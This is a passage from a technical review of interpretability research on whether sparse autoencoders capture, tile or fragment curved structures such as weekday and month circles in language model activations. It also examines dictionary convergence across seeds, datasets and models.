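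The TopK autoencoders had 512 latents and were trained on two million samples, at nine sparsity settings from k = 3 to k = 25. Each shape could be scored separately because it was known which shapes each sample contained and where the points lay.

Their main score is the restricted R², which measures how much of one shape a few latents can rebuild:

1. Take the evaluation samples that contain the shape, along with the shape's true contribution to each.
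2. Choose the decoder direction that explains most of the variance in those contributions, remove what it explains, and repeat until there are n directions.
3. Keep the coefficients that the autoencoder gave these n latents on the full mixed samples, and set all the others to zero.
4. Decode, and compute the fraction of the true contribution's variance that the result explains.

A score near 1 when n equals the embedding dimension indicates capture.

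Support size is the number of latents that fire on at least 10% of a shape's points, after discarding each latent's weakest activations. Receptive-field spread measures how much of the shape a latent covers. It is the average distance between the points where the latent fires, divided by the average distance between points on the whole shape. A latent that fires on a tight cluster scores near 0, one that fires on half a circle scores about 0.73, and one that fires everywhere scores 1. Bhalla and colleagues take the median of these scores over the latents in the support.

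The restricted R² peaked near k = 4 and fell on either side. Bhalla and colleagues interpret this pattern as showing the three regimes in turn, with shattering at low k, capture in between, and dilution at high k.

The evidence for dilution at high k seems sound, but there are reasons to doubt that the peak is capture. The only setting below 4 was k = 3, which gives an autoencoder three active latents for four shapes, so the drop from k = 4 to k = 3 may just reflect the missing latent. Even k = 4 allows only one active latent per shape on average, while spanning the subspaces of four randomly chosen shapes takes an average of 10.5. On a circle, two latents that are never active together can explain at most half the variance. The pairwise couplings between latents separate most cleanly by shape when k is about 8 to 16, which includes 10.5.

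Restricted R² also understates how well the four-latent code, made of two pairs of opposite latents, reconstructs a circle. Once the procedure has chosen two perpendicular latents, no variance is left in the plane, so it does not choose their opposites. The two chosen latents reconstruct only half the variance, although all four together reconstruct the circle exactly.

Support size has the reverse problem, since it can miss tiles. Dividing 512 latents evenly among 48 shapes would give each shape ten or eleven. If eleven latents covered equal, separate parts of a circle, each would fire on about 9% of it and none would count.

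*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer result with a successor benchmark. It mixed 128 shapes in 128 dimensions, half of them straight segments and half curved, again four at a time. The TopK autoencoder could use as many latents per shape as the shape has embedding dimensions. Its best result over a range of settings explained about 53% of the variance on average. A procedure given the true subspaces reached 99%, so the information was present but the autoencoder did not organise it compactly. The 53% average includes the straight segments, which suit a single direction, so it does not measure performance on curved shapes alone.

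### How far the results carry over

An experimenter who knows the true shapes can check whether ten latents around a circle belong together, whereas an analyst studying a language model has to argue that they do. But the artificial data are much cleaner than any network's activations. Bhalla and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of only 10^−5 to shapes of average size 1, so that their benchmark's score reflects geometry rather than the ability to remove noise. Fel and colleagues add none. These experiments therefore don't show whether an autoencoder would still tile a faint curve in noisy activations or ignore it.

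Both benchmarks also sample positions at random over each whole shape, while ordinary text mentions the seven days of the week and rarely anything between them. The sound experiment by Amil and colleagues suggests that this difference matters, because the tiles moved to where the samples were. The shapes also appear independently of one another, unlike the topics in a text. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) say that the usual artificial-data experiments are too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. Their own benchmark contains planted features that correlate and form hierarchies. On it, one type of autoencoder with a more expressive encoder reconstructed the data better by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the planted features, so good reconstruction of artificial data doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found them.

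The 48 shapes are less varied than their number suggests, because Bhalla and colleagues rescale every shape to the same average size. Their six circles differed only in radius, so rescaling makes them identical. The same happens to the spheres, disks and segments. The shapes' embedding dimensions add up to 126, just under the 128 available, so all 48 could have had perpendicular subspaces, although their random orientations make them overlap somewhat. This is not superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' own definition. In the successor benchmark, the shapes' dimensions add up to nearly twice the number available, which is closer to what researchers believe about language models.

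Finally, because the experimenters put the curves in the data themselves, their results show what an autoencoder does with a circle but not whether language models contain any. Neither benchmark includes a matched dataset without curves, for example one with seven tight clusters in place of each circle. The results would be more informative about real dictionaries if the same measurements had also been made on such a dataset.

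## Curved structure observed in trained language models

Before 2024 there were only hints that language models contain curves, such as a helix in the vectors that GPT-2 uses to mark token position. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, the paper that reported the weekday circle, was the first systematic search. Engels and colleagues needed a way to distinguish a feature that needs several dimensions from a few simpler features that appear together, and to search without knowing in advance what they would find.

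### Features that don't split

Engels and colleagues treat a feature as a function that gives each input in some subset a point f in a space of one or more dimensions. An analyst may rotate and shift the axes of that space and then divide the coordinates into two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of axes makes either of these true:

- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b);
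- the points fall into two groups that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them.

A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of place names might be independent, in which case location is two features. A dog-breed feature with one direction per breed also splits, because each breed's coordinate is zero for every other breed.

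Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers replaced the conditions with two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where the minimum is over rotations and I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one coordinate tells you about the other. A score of zero means that some rotation makes the two coordinates independent. The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] )

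where the maximum is over directions v and offsets c. This is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin straight band, whose width depends on ε (0.1 in their tests). An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

Neither score measures continuity. Suppose seven equally common days sit exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon. This arrangement is reducible under the strict definition, because a line through two corners contains two sevenths of the points, but the scores barely reflect that. By direct calculation, M is 0.29 for the seven points and 0.22 for a complete circle, and S for the seven points is high, at 1.95 bits. Seven perpendicular directions would give an M of 0.86 if it were measured in all seven dimensions. Engels and colleagues measured both scores only in two-dimensional projections, where much of that difference can disappear.

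### Finding the circles with sparse autoencoders

The search itself relied on sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder tiles a circle, neighbouring tiles have similar decoder directions, so a group of similar directions may cover the whole shape. The procedure has three steps:

1. Group the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
2. Run the autoencoder on many activations and reconstruct each one from a single group's latents, skipping activations on which none of them fires.
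3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the reconstructions vary most, and inspect the resulting planes by eye or with the two scores.

In a trial on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, this recovered both almost exactly.

Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 autoencoder latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500 of the groups. One group arranged the weekdays in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. They also trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on Mistral 7B, a larger open model. At layer 8 they inspected some 2,000 of about 2,700 groups and again found weekdays and months, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity,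 which changes the radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

The scores helped with the search but couldn't replace inspecting the groups by eye. Ranking the 1,000 GPT-2 groups by S × (1 − M) put weekdays 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Another reasonable way of combining the scores put months 105th.

The best-known evidence for curves in language models came from sparse autoencoders, which counts against the claim that the method cannot represent curved structure at all. The evidence fits the weaker objection well, because no single latent looked like part of a circle until someone grouped the latents and plotted the result.

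The search also found few shapes, only five in about 2,500 inspected groups. Engels and colleagues didn't know whether such features are rare, whether most of them need more than two dimensions, or whether their clustering was too weak. The clustering would certainly miss a shape that an autoencoder represents with a few perpendicular latents. The low count is therefore weak evidence that curves are rare, and it doesn't support the idea that they are everywhere.

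### Calendar arithmetic

A circle would be a natural way for a model to store weekdays or months it has to add to, because counting past the last one leads back to the first. Engels and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for weekdays and 144 for months. Mistral 7B got 31 weekdays and 125 months right, and Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as random guessing would, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can use it for this arithmetic.

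The researchers tested whether the two larger models use their circular representations of the days by changing the activation at the starting day's token. They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to a circle, moved the point to another day's position, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day, and usually more than replacing all five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day's information to the final token.

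The circle from the autoencoder worked nearly as well at layer 8 of Mistral as one fitted to the task's own activations. Engels and colleagues measured the effect in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. On average, the new answer ended up 2.58 ahead of the old one with the fitted circle and 2.01 ahead with the circle in the plane from the weekday latents. When they applied both layer 8 circles at layer 6, the fitted one had almost no effect (the old answer stayed ahead by 0.03), while the autoencoder's put the new answer 2.32 ahead. They took this as a hint that the autoencoder had found something closer to the model's own representation.

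They also moved the point to positions where no day lies, including the interior of the circle and up to twice its radius. The model's answer depended mostly on the angle. This result is consistent with a circle, but also with seven separate day directions in the same plane. If later layers compare the point with each of the seven and pick the best match, the plane divides into seven sectors. These experiments show that the plane matters for the answer, but not whether the model treats positions between two days as meaningful.

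The answer days also form a circle, though ordinary PCA doesn't show it. At layer 25 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues used regression to subtract everything that depended on the starting day alone or the number of days alone. The answer days formed a clear circle in what remained, which would not be expected if the model represented them as seven unrelated directions.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

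The weekday points in these plots cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with almost nothing in between. That could mean the model stores seven separate items, or only that intermediate values rarely appear in text. Mistral's circles do contain a few intermediate points. "Weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

Engels and colleagues tested this with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In a plane fitted to the unmodified weekdays at layer 30, the "very early" phrase for each day lay closer to the day before, and the "very late" phrase lay closer to the day after. Olah had asked for this kind of evidence, using the example of midnight on Tuesday.

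The test isn't decisive, because a mixture of two separate day features would also land between the two days. If "very late on Monday" activates a Monday feature and, more weakly, a Tuesday feature, their sum moves towards Tuesday. An equal average of two neighbouring days lies on the straight line between them, at 90% of the circle's radius. Distinguishing that line from the arc requires detecting a 10% difference in radius, while the radius also varies with intensity. The test also shows only where the activations lie, not whether the model uses the difference.

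### Distance along a curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer one account of why curves arise. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them. An atomic feature has a single value, years have values along a line, and dates have values around a loop. If the model represents different values by different directions, and small changes in value by small changes in direction, then the directions form a shape with the same topology as the set of values. The theory therefore predicts seven isolated points for a feature with seven isolated values.

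To get from topology to distance, Modell and colleagues assume that for two nearby values, the cosine similarity of their directions is a decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart. Since g(0) = 1, the representations of two values a small distance d apart are about √(−2g′(0))·d apart. Adding up these short steps gives their theorem that lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept. The straight-line distance between two points on the curve need not be proportional to their distance in the concept.

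Modell and colleagues tested whether distance along a curve in a model's representations matches distance between the concepts represented. They used years in GPT-2, with the latents that Engels and colleagues had grouped, and colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model. They estimated distance along each curve by adding up the distances between neighbouring points. The years were in nearly perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were too far apart. Modell and colleagues then tried a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and the correlation between the two distances rose to 0.99. This scale is plausible for a model trained on text that discusses recent years in more detail. However, they chose it after the obvious scale had failed on the same data, so the 0.99 partly reflects their choice of scale. For dates, the correlation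 was 0.97 on the obvious scale, while the evidence for colours was weaker.

Modell and colleagues suggest that a model bends its line of years because this makes the line more useful to later layers, which begin by computing linear functions of the activation. A linear function applied to a straight line can only rise or fall steadily with the year. If the line bends through more dimensions, a linear function can also pick out the middle of the century. Modell and colleagues did not test whether training produces bends for this reason.

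### Symmetry in language statistics

A second account needs no such use for the curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, study word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. Write Pᵢ for the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ for how often i and j appear together. Such models approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

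Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

whose entries are positive for words that occur together more often than chance.

Now suppose that for two months this number depends only on the gap between them, so that March and May are as closely associated as June and August. Each row of the month matrix is then the previous row shifted along by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves that go around the year a whole number of times. A month at angle θ in the year gets the coordinates

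a₁cos θ, a₁sin θ, a₂cos 2θ, a₂sin 2θ, …

In Wikipedia, the association between two months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them, so the slow waves are the largest. PCA orders components by size, so a plot of the top two shows a circle. The faster waves appear as ripples in further dimensions. Years don't wrap around, and a similar calculation gives them a rippled open curve, like the one found for character counts in a model deciding where to break a line.

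Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model. They then removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics. The months (with "May" left out) still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" is associated with December and "hurricane" with August. A handful of such seasonal words was enough to restore the order, while number words such as "one" and "seventeen" did not restore it.

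This explains the calendar order, which Mendel had found unexplained. It also makes a circle weaker evidence that the model represents a continuous variable. A word embedding has only twelve month vectors and does no calendar arithmetic, yet those vectors form a circle. The twelve directions could still be atomic features, with angles between them that reflect which words occur together. Karkada and colleagues prove their results only for word embeddings, and they point out that language models also adjust to context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer, which their theory doesn't explain.

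Their model also suggests how much variance a flat circle leaves out. If each month were associated only with itself, all the waves would be equally large and the months would be twelve perpendicular directions. Any plane would then hold 2/11 of the variance among them, or 18%. The share in the circle's plane grows as the association between months falls off more slowly, but a direct calculation for exponential decay shows that it never exceeds 63%. Separate directions and a flat circle are therefore two ends of a range, and months whose association decays exponentially can't form a completely flat circle.

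Modell and colleagues saw something similar in Mistral. When they plotted the weekday and month activations in three dimensions instead of two, the circles also rose and fell along the third dimension.

### Nine concepts in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues conducted the widest survey so far. In the second half of their study, they moved from artificial shapes to layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined nine concepts: colour, temperature, age, geography, weekday, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. For most of them, they filled in a template, such as "They are {age} years old" with 99 different ages, and recorded the activation at the last token. PCA showed smooth shapes, including a circle for days, a helix for years and a bowl-like surface for colours. Moving activations along some of these shapes also changed the model's output smoothly.

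To see how autoencoders represent the shapes, they trained five architectures on activations from 500 million tokens of general text. These were L1, JumpReLU, TopK and two variants of TopK: BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active latents across a batch, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They analyzed only the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations, which were 16 of the 25 they listed.

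Bhalla and colleagues scored each shape with the restricted R² from their benchmark. Averaged over shapes and architectures, the score rose as they allowed more latents, and it levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the shape's embedding dimension. They conclude that real autoencoders are in the dilution regime, not the capture regime.

The conclusion that there is no compact capture seems right, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Part of it arises because coefficients must be non-negative, which forces an autoencoder to use more than two latents for a circle. Another part may arise because the curves have more dimensions than assumed. Nobody knows the true embedding dimension of a curve in Llama, and if the weekdays have ripples like those that Karkada and colleagues derive for months, they need more than two dimensions. Latents that represent the ripples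 would then be counted as redundant even though they are needed to represent the curve.

Individual latents are easier to interpret. Most fired on a limited stretch of a shape, rising and falling smoothly, and overlapped with others. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a company post about the study, gives the example of temperature, where a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fired at one end and one for extreme heat fired at the other. When Bhalla and colleagues coloured the space around the weekdays by the most active latent, each day had its own region. The regions were angular sectors for TopK and had straight boundaries for L1. Hindupur and colleagues had predicted these shapes from the encoders alone, so the borders between regions reflect the autoencoder rather than Llama.

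The latents for years looked different. In most of the autoencoders, some latents fired on all the years ending in the same digit, while others marked the decade. A helix that turns once per decade would explain this, with the digit as the angle and the decade as the height. So would two separate features, one for the last digit and one for the decade, which a model could add together. The digit latents might also come from tokenisation. If Llama's tokeniser splits 1987 into "198" and "7", the last token is just the digit, and a latent for "7" would fire every ten years whatever shape the years form.

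Bhalla and colleagues did this work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that says it is developing new architectures for finding manifolds. Goodfire therefore has an interest in the finding that sparse autoencoders fragment them. There is no particular reason to doubt the measurements, since the code is public and the tiling agrees with what other groups found on artificial circles. The interest matters more for the choice of concepts, because the researchers expected all nine to vary smoothly or to have a clear structure.

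That choice limits what can be inferred from the survey about how common curves are. A template holds the rest of the sentence fixed and varies one quantity, so most of the variation among the activations must come from that quantity. PCA then picks the projection in which the variation is largest. If activations become steadily less similar as the values get further apart, as they do for temperatures or ages, PCA will show a smooth curve even if the model never uses it as a curve. The survey shows that such curves exist for at least some concepts, and that autoencoders tile them. It doesn't include concepts like "Hebrew" or "legal language", which a single direction might fully represent.

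Temperature and age are still better evidence of continuity than weekdays, because the prompts cover 150 temperatures and 99 ages but only seven days. The weekday prompts could provide more evidence than the circle alone, since each of the 420 prompts gives a time as well as a day ("It's {time} on {day}"). If the activation moved steadily around the circle from midnight to midnight, that would be hard to explain with seven isolated features. If it stayed in seven clusters whatever the time, the circle would show only how those clusters are arranged.

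## Comparing dictionaries that were trained separately

If a network builds its activations from one fixed set of directions, autoencoders trained separately on those activations should find many of the same ones. Researchers can check this without labels or guesses about which concepts are curved. Smith knew of no evidence that dictionaries converge in this way. Peng and colleagues say the conventional wisdom is that latents are unstable, a view they try to overturn with their atomic theory.

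### What the atomic theory claims

The theory takes the linear representation hypothesis as a postulate. Every activation is exactly Az(x), where the columns of A are M directions of length one and z(x) is a list of M non-negative coefficients, at most K of them above zero. The directions must also satisfy an independence condition. For some fixed γ above zero, every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries has

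‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

No direction can then be a weighted sum of 2K − 1 or fewer others, so two different lists of K coefficients always give different activations.

If the inputs are varied enough, a uniqueness theorem follows for any other dictionary that also describes every activation exactly and meets the independence condition. Such a dictionary can't use fewer entries per input than the original, and if it matches the original in both size and entries per input, it is the same dictionary. If it has fewer directions, it needs at least twice as many entries for some input. Peng and colleagues therefore call the original features atomic. They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. If the only word for a tree meant "a tree beside a sidewalk", describing a tree in a field would take a second word meaning "without the sidewalk".

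The condition for "varied enough" is called richness. It requires that, for every set of K atoms, some inputs use exactly those atoms, with coefficients that don't all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

Real autoencoders have too few latents and reconstruct activations only approximately. The recovery principle, the theory's main result, covers this case. Let pᵢ be how often atom i is active, and let T(m) be the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. A dictionary of m latents with the right sparsity and a loss close enough to the optimum recovers atom i whenever

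pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. Larger dictionaries have a smaller T(m), so they recover more atoms, starting with the most common.

The guarantee is weak, covering only on the order of m^(1−1/α) atoms for a dictionary of m latents when the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as i^−α with α above 1. With α = 1.5 and 4,096 latents, that is about 16 atoms, ignoring the constant. There is no guarantee when α is below 1, and Michaud and colleagues found that the frequencies of Gemma Scope latents fall that slowly, although latents may not correspond to atoms. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, trained autoencoders recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. A high rate of matching between real dictionaries would therefore support the existence of atoms, but the theorem doesn't determine how high the rate should be.

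Peng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for hierarchies, in which a parent atom is active whenever one of its children is. A large enough dictionary then has separate latents for the parent and each child. Dorrell's condition rules out such nested pairs, but only under an L1 penalty, where merging them lowers the loss. Peng and colleagues instead limit the number of active latents, so keeping both adds no penalty if the limit is high enough.

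### Matches across sizes, datasets and hierarchies

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million such vectors, raising k from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. These vectors are the models' final outputs, so the results may not carry over to the inner layers of a chat model. The researchers call testing inner layers a natural next step.

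The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. To test this, the researchers paired latents one to one, accepting only pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine that high. In the dictionaries of size 4,096, 73% of latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a partner in all five larger dictionaries. When the researchers instead required the latents' coefficients to have a correlation of at least 0.7 across the texts, the figures were 60% and 66%.

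Dictionaries trained on different data should also share latents. The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five mixtures of texts, and between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in another mixture's dictionary. For PCA directions the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. However, only two of the ten pairs of mixtures have no source dataset in common. PCA is also a weak baseline, because a small change in the data can rotate its axes a long way when they carry similar amounts of variance. A clustering method such as k-means, which assigns each text to its nearest cluster centre, would have been a harder test, but the researchers used k-means only to compare how common the clusters and latents were. The clusters shrank as their number grew, while larger dictionaries kept about as many common latents as small ones and added rarer ones. The shrinking was almost inevitable,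 since each text belongs to only one cluster.

One surprising prediction is that a parent latent that disappears as the dictionary grows will return when the dictionary grows further. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that match labels in three hierarchies: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the taxonomy of species. They chose the best latent and threshold for each label on one part of the data and scored them on the rest. The average score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents for every level of each hierarchy. The continent result required a prompt that asked which continent a city is in, because without one no dictionary had a latent that detected continents reliably.

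The parent latent for words beginning with "a" disappeared and returned as predicted. With 512 latents, the best latent for "a" fired on at least 88% of the test words in each of four groups: words beginning "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24% to 39% of each of the other groups. With 131,072 latents, it fired on at least 93% of every group. But this pattern went away when the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest ones. The parent may therefore have disappeared because k was too low and returned because k rose, with the number of latents having little effect. This result doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes a suitable k, but it removes most of the evidence for the surprising prediction.

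### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose reported that dictionaries learn different latents even when only the random seed differs. Peng and colleagues found the same in part when they retrained three of their Gemini dictionaries. Their results, using the cosine threshold of 0.7, were:

| Latents in dictionary | Match in a dictionary of the same size with another seed | Match in every larger dictionary |
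|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

Almost half of the latents in the 32,768-latent dictionary would have no close counterpart if the dictionary were retrained. This is a serious problem for treating a list of latents as an inventory of the network, but less of a problem for the atomic theory, which predicts only that an undersized dictionary will contain the most common atoms. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time.

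This fits the recovery principle, but it would also be likely under other accounts. Common patterns have more training examples, so an autoencoder should estimate their directions more consistently whether they are atoms or parts of a curve. A match also doesn't establish that a latent has a clear meaning. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that, in vision models, standard measures of an autoencoder's quality did not correlate with one another or with an interpretability score.

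Bhalla and colleagues offer another explanation for why separately trained dictionaries differ. If a concept lies on a manifold, many sets of axes or tiles describe it equally well, so different training runs may learn different ones.

### Would the tiles of a circle match?

This explanation doesn't work for a flat circle at the threshold of 0.7. Suppose two dictionaries each cover the circle with N evenly spaced latents, but one set is rotated by an arbitrary angle. Each latent in one set is then within 180/N degrees of a latent in the other. For N = 4, that is 45 degrees, a cosine of 0.71, so every latent has a partner. The same holds if the second dictionary has more latents on the circle than the first. Latents that tile a circle would therefore count as persistent, although nothing about the circle favours one set of directions over another.

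When a structure has three or more dimensions, two dictionaries can describe it in equivalent ways and still have latents that don't match. The direction midway between three perpendicular axes, for example, has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of them. Bhalla and colleagues' explanation is therefore more plausible for colours or places than for weekdays.

Tiles are less likely to pass the test on coefficients, because they get narrower as their number grows. Suppose the data are spread evenly around the circle, most texts don't involve it, and every coefficient takes its ideal value. Two tilings of eight latents each still match, with a correlation of at least 0.73 between paired latents. But a latent from a tiling of eight has a correlation of at most 0.67 with any latent from a tiling of 32, so it would not count as persistent.

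The 60% to 66% of latents that persisted when compared by their coefficients are therefore better evidence for atoms than the roughly 70% that persisted when compared by direction. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the one with 4,096, yet most latents in the smaller dictionary were not replaced by much narrower ones. However, latents would also persist if they belonged to a tiling that stops growing early, or if seven of them each covered one of seven tight weekday clusters.

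### Twelve latents for the months

The atomic theory also has to explain why related decoder directions lie close together. Peng and colleagues suggest that many learned directions are "molecules", mixtures of atoms that often occur together. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, one fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these. Among latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine between decoder directions fell from 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.01 in the largest, although k also doubled from 64 to 128.

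This could account for some of the clusters that Mendel pointed to, but it doesn't explain calendar order. If every month's direction included the same "month" atom in the same proportion, that atom would raise the cosine between all pairs of months equally, so the atom would not bring January closer to February than to July.

Peng and colleagues argue in their Appendix I that the order can come from the coefficients instead. They gave the Gemini model all 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31", without a year. They then ran PCA on the coefficients of twelve month-related latents in the largest dictionary, without using the decoder directions. The dates formed a curved arrangement like the one in the original embeddings. Eight colour latents gave a similar result for 374 strongly coloured hex codes. The researchers conclude that curved structure is compatible with atoms, because latents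 that fire together in a regular pattern are enough to produce it.

The result shows that an ordered curve needs no special arrangement of decoder directions. But calendar order can appear in the coefficients only if dates in neighbouring months share active latents. If each month's latent were off for every other month, the coefficients would not show which months are adjacent. Tiling also predicts that neighbouring latents along a curve overlap, and autoencoders show this overlap in Llama. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish between twelve month features that are often active together and a continuous variable with each of twelve latents covering part of it.

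The demonstration also uses selected examples. The researchers chose the latents and filtered the colours through exploratory inspection, and they don't report how often choosing latents in a similar way would produce a curve for concepts with no natural order.

### Curves that break the theorems' assumptions

Two short arguments, which are not from Peng and colleagues, show that the theorems don't cover some of the curves in dispute.

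Suppose activations x and −x both occur, as they would at opposite points of a circle centred on the origin. If x = Az and −x = Az′, then A(z + z′) = 0. The coefficients can't be negative, so nothing cancels in z + z′, which is therefore a non-zero vector with at most 2K non-zero entries. Under the independence condition, A can't map such a vector to zero, so the postulate fails.

Exact opposites are probably rare in real activations, which contain much more than the day of the week. But flat circles conflict with the independence condition even without opposites. Any three directions in one plane are dependent, so if K is at least 2, no three atoms can share a plane. Under the theory, the weekday circle therefore can't be seven atoms in one plane. Their directions must spread into other dimensions, as they would with the ripples derived by Karkada and colleagues. If they spread only a little,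 γ is small, and the proof of the recovery principle needs a larger C, which weakens the guarantee.

The other argument concerns richness, an assumption of the uniqueness theorem that fails if several coefficients always vary together. Capture violates it because no input uses one latent of the fixed group without the others. Tiling also violates it, because richness requires inputs that combine latents on opposite sides of a circle, and these never fire together. Any two atoms that exclude each other violate it too, so the theorem assumes a great deal even for ordinary categories.

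The recovery principle has weaker conditions. It allows atoms that never occur together, but each atom must occur reasonably often without any given other one, which rules out capture. The coefficients of the active atoms must also take every combination of values between 0 and 1. On a circle of fixed radius, the coefficient of one tile determines its neighbour's, so this condition fails too. Dictionaries might still converge on the same latents for a curve, but the theorems give no reason to expect it.

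### Different architectures and different models

Bhalla and colleagues compared dictionaries with different architectures for the same layer of Llama. They measured alignment with optimal transport, which finds how to turn one set of points into another with the least total movement. The decoder directions aligned weakly. The coefficients on random text were slightly more consistent, but still did not align clearly. On inputs from a single manifold, such as the temperature prompts, the coefficients aligned strongly. They conclude that the dictionaries share the shapes but not the individual latents.

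The weak alignment of latents is informative, although part of it must come from the architectures, since each encoder is biased towards different regions. The strong alignment on manifolds is less informative. Good reconstruction preserves geometry, so any two accurate autoencoders should preserve the same arrangement of the temperature prompts, however they divide the prompts among latents. The same should be true of seven unrelated clusters. A comparison using categories with no natural order, such as professions, would help to show whether the alignment is related to curves.

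Peng and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, between dictionaries for two different models. About 11,000 latents in the largest Gemini dictionary, only 8% of the total, had a partner in the largest Nemotron dictionary with a correlation of at least 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the number rises to about 27,000. Pairs with correlations of around 0.6 include latents for topics as specific as trade tariffs and half-angle identities in trigonometry. The researchers speculate that some atoms belong to the world that text describes rather than to any one model. The matches could also arise because both models learned from similar text, and matching latents could be tiles of a curve that both models learned.

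The two groups' results are compatible. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of one architecture and counted latents for every topic in a large corpus, while Bhalla and colleagues varied the architecture and studied only nine chosen concepts. A model could store jazz and Burger King as atoms and temperature as a curve. If curves take up a few hundred latents in a dictionary of thousands, most latents could persist even if those few hundred do not.

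We can therefore learn little about curves from the overall persistence rate. The rate for latents on a known curve would be more useful, but Peng and colleagues don't report it for the months. Their twelve latents for the months come from the largest dictionary, so there was no larger one in which to look for partners.

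## Sequences: rotation and trajectories across tokens

Training a standard sparse autoencoder ignores the order in which a text produces its activations. The loss over a text of T tokens is a sum of T terms, one per activation, so shuffling the activations doesn't change the loss of any dictionary or which dictionary is best. BatchTopK links the activations in a batch, but it also ignores their order. An analyst could therefore match every latent between two dictionaries and still learn nothing about the order of the activations.

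Latents can still represent some facts about order. Attention copies information from earlier tokens into the current activation, so one activation may encode that this is the third item in a list, and a latent can represent it. An analyst can also run a trained autoencoder over a text and watch the coefficients change from token to token. But the dictionary can't contain a property of the sequence that isn't in its individual activations. If one model moves a point clockwise around a circle and another moves it anticlockwise through the same positions, the best dictionary is the same for both.

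### What a steady rotation looks like

Suppose eight latents tile a circle at intervals of 45 degrees, and the activation turns by 15 degrees at every token. With the exact two-latent code for a circle, the coefficients are:

| Token | Angle | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 15° | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 2 | 30° | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 45° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
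| 4 | 60° | 0 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 75° | 0 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Latent A fades out as B fades in, then B fades out as C fades in. A full turn takes 24 tokens, and each latent fires on five of them, so someone inspecting B alone would see a short burst every 24 tokens. The rotation is visible only in the regular order in which the latents fire.

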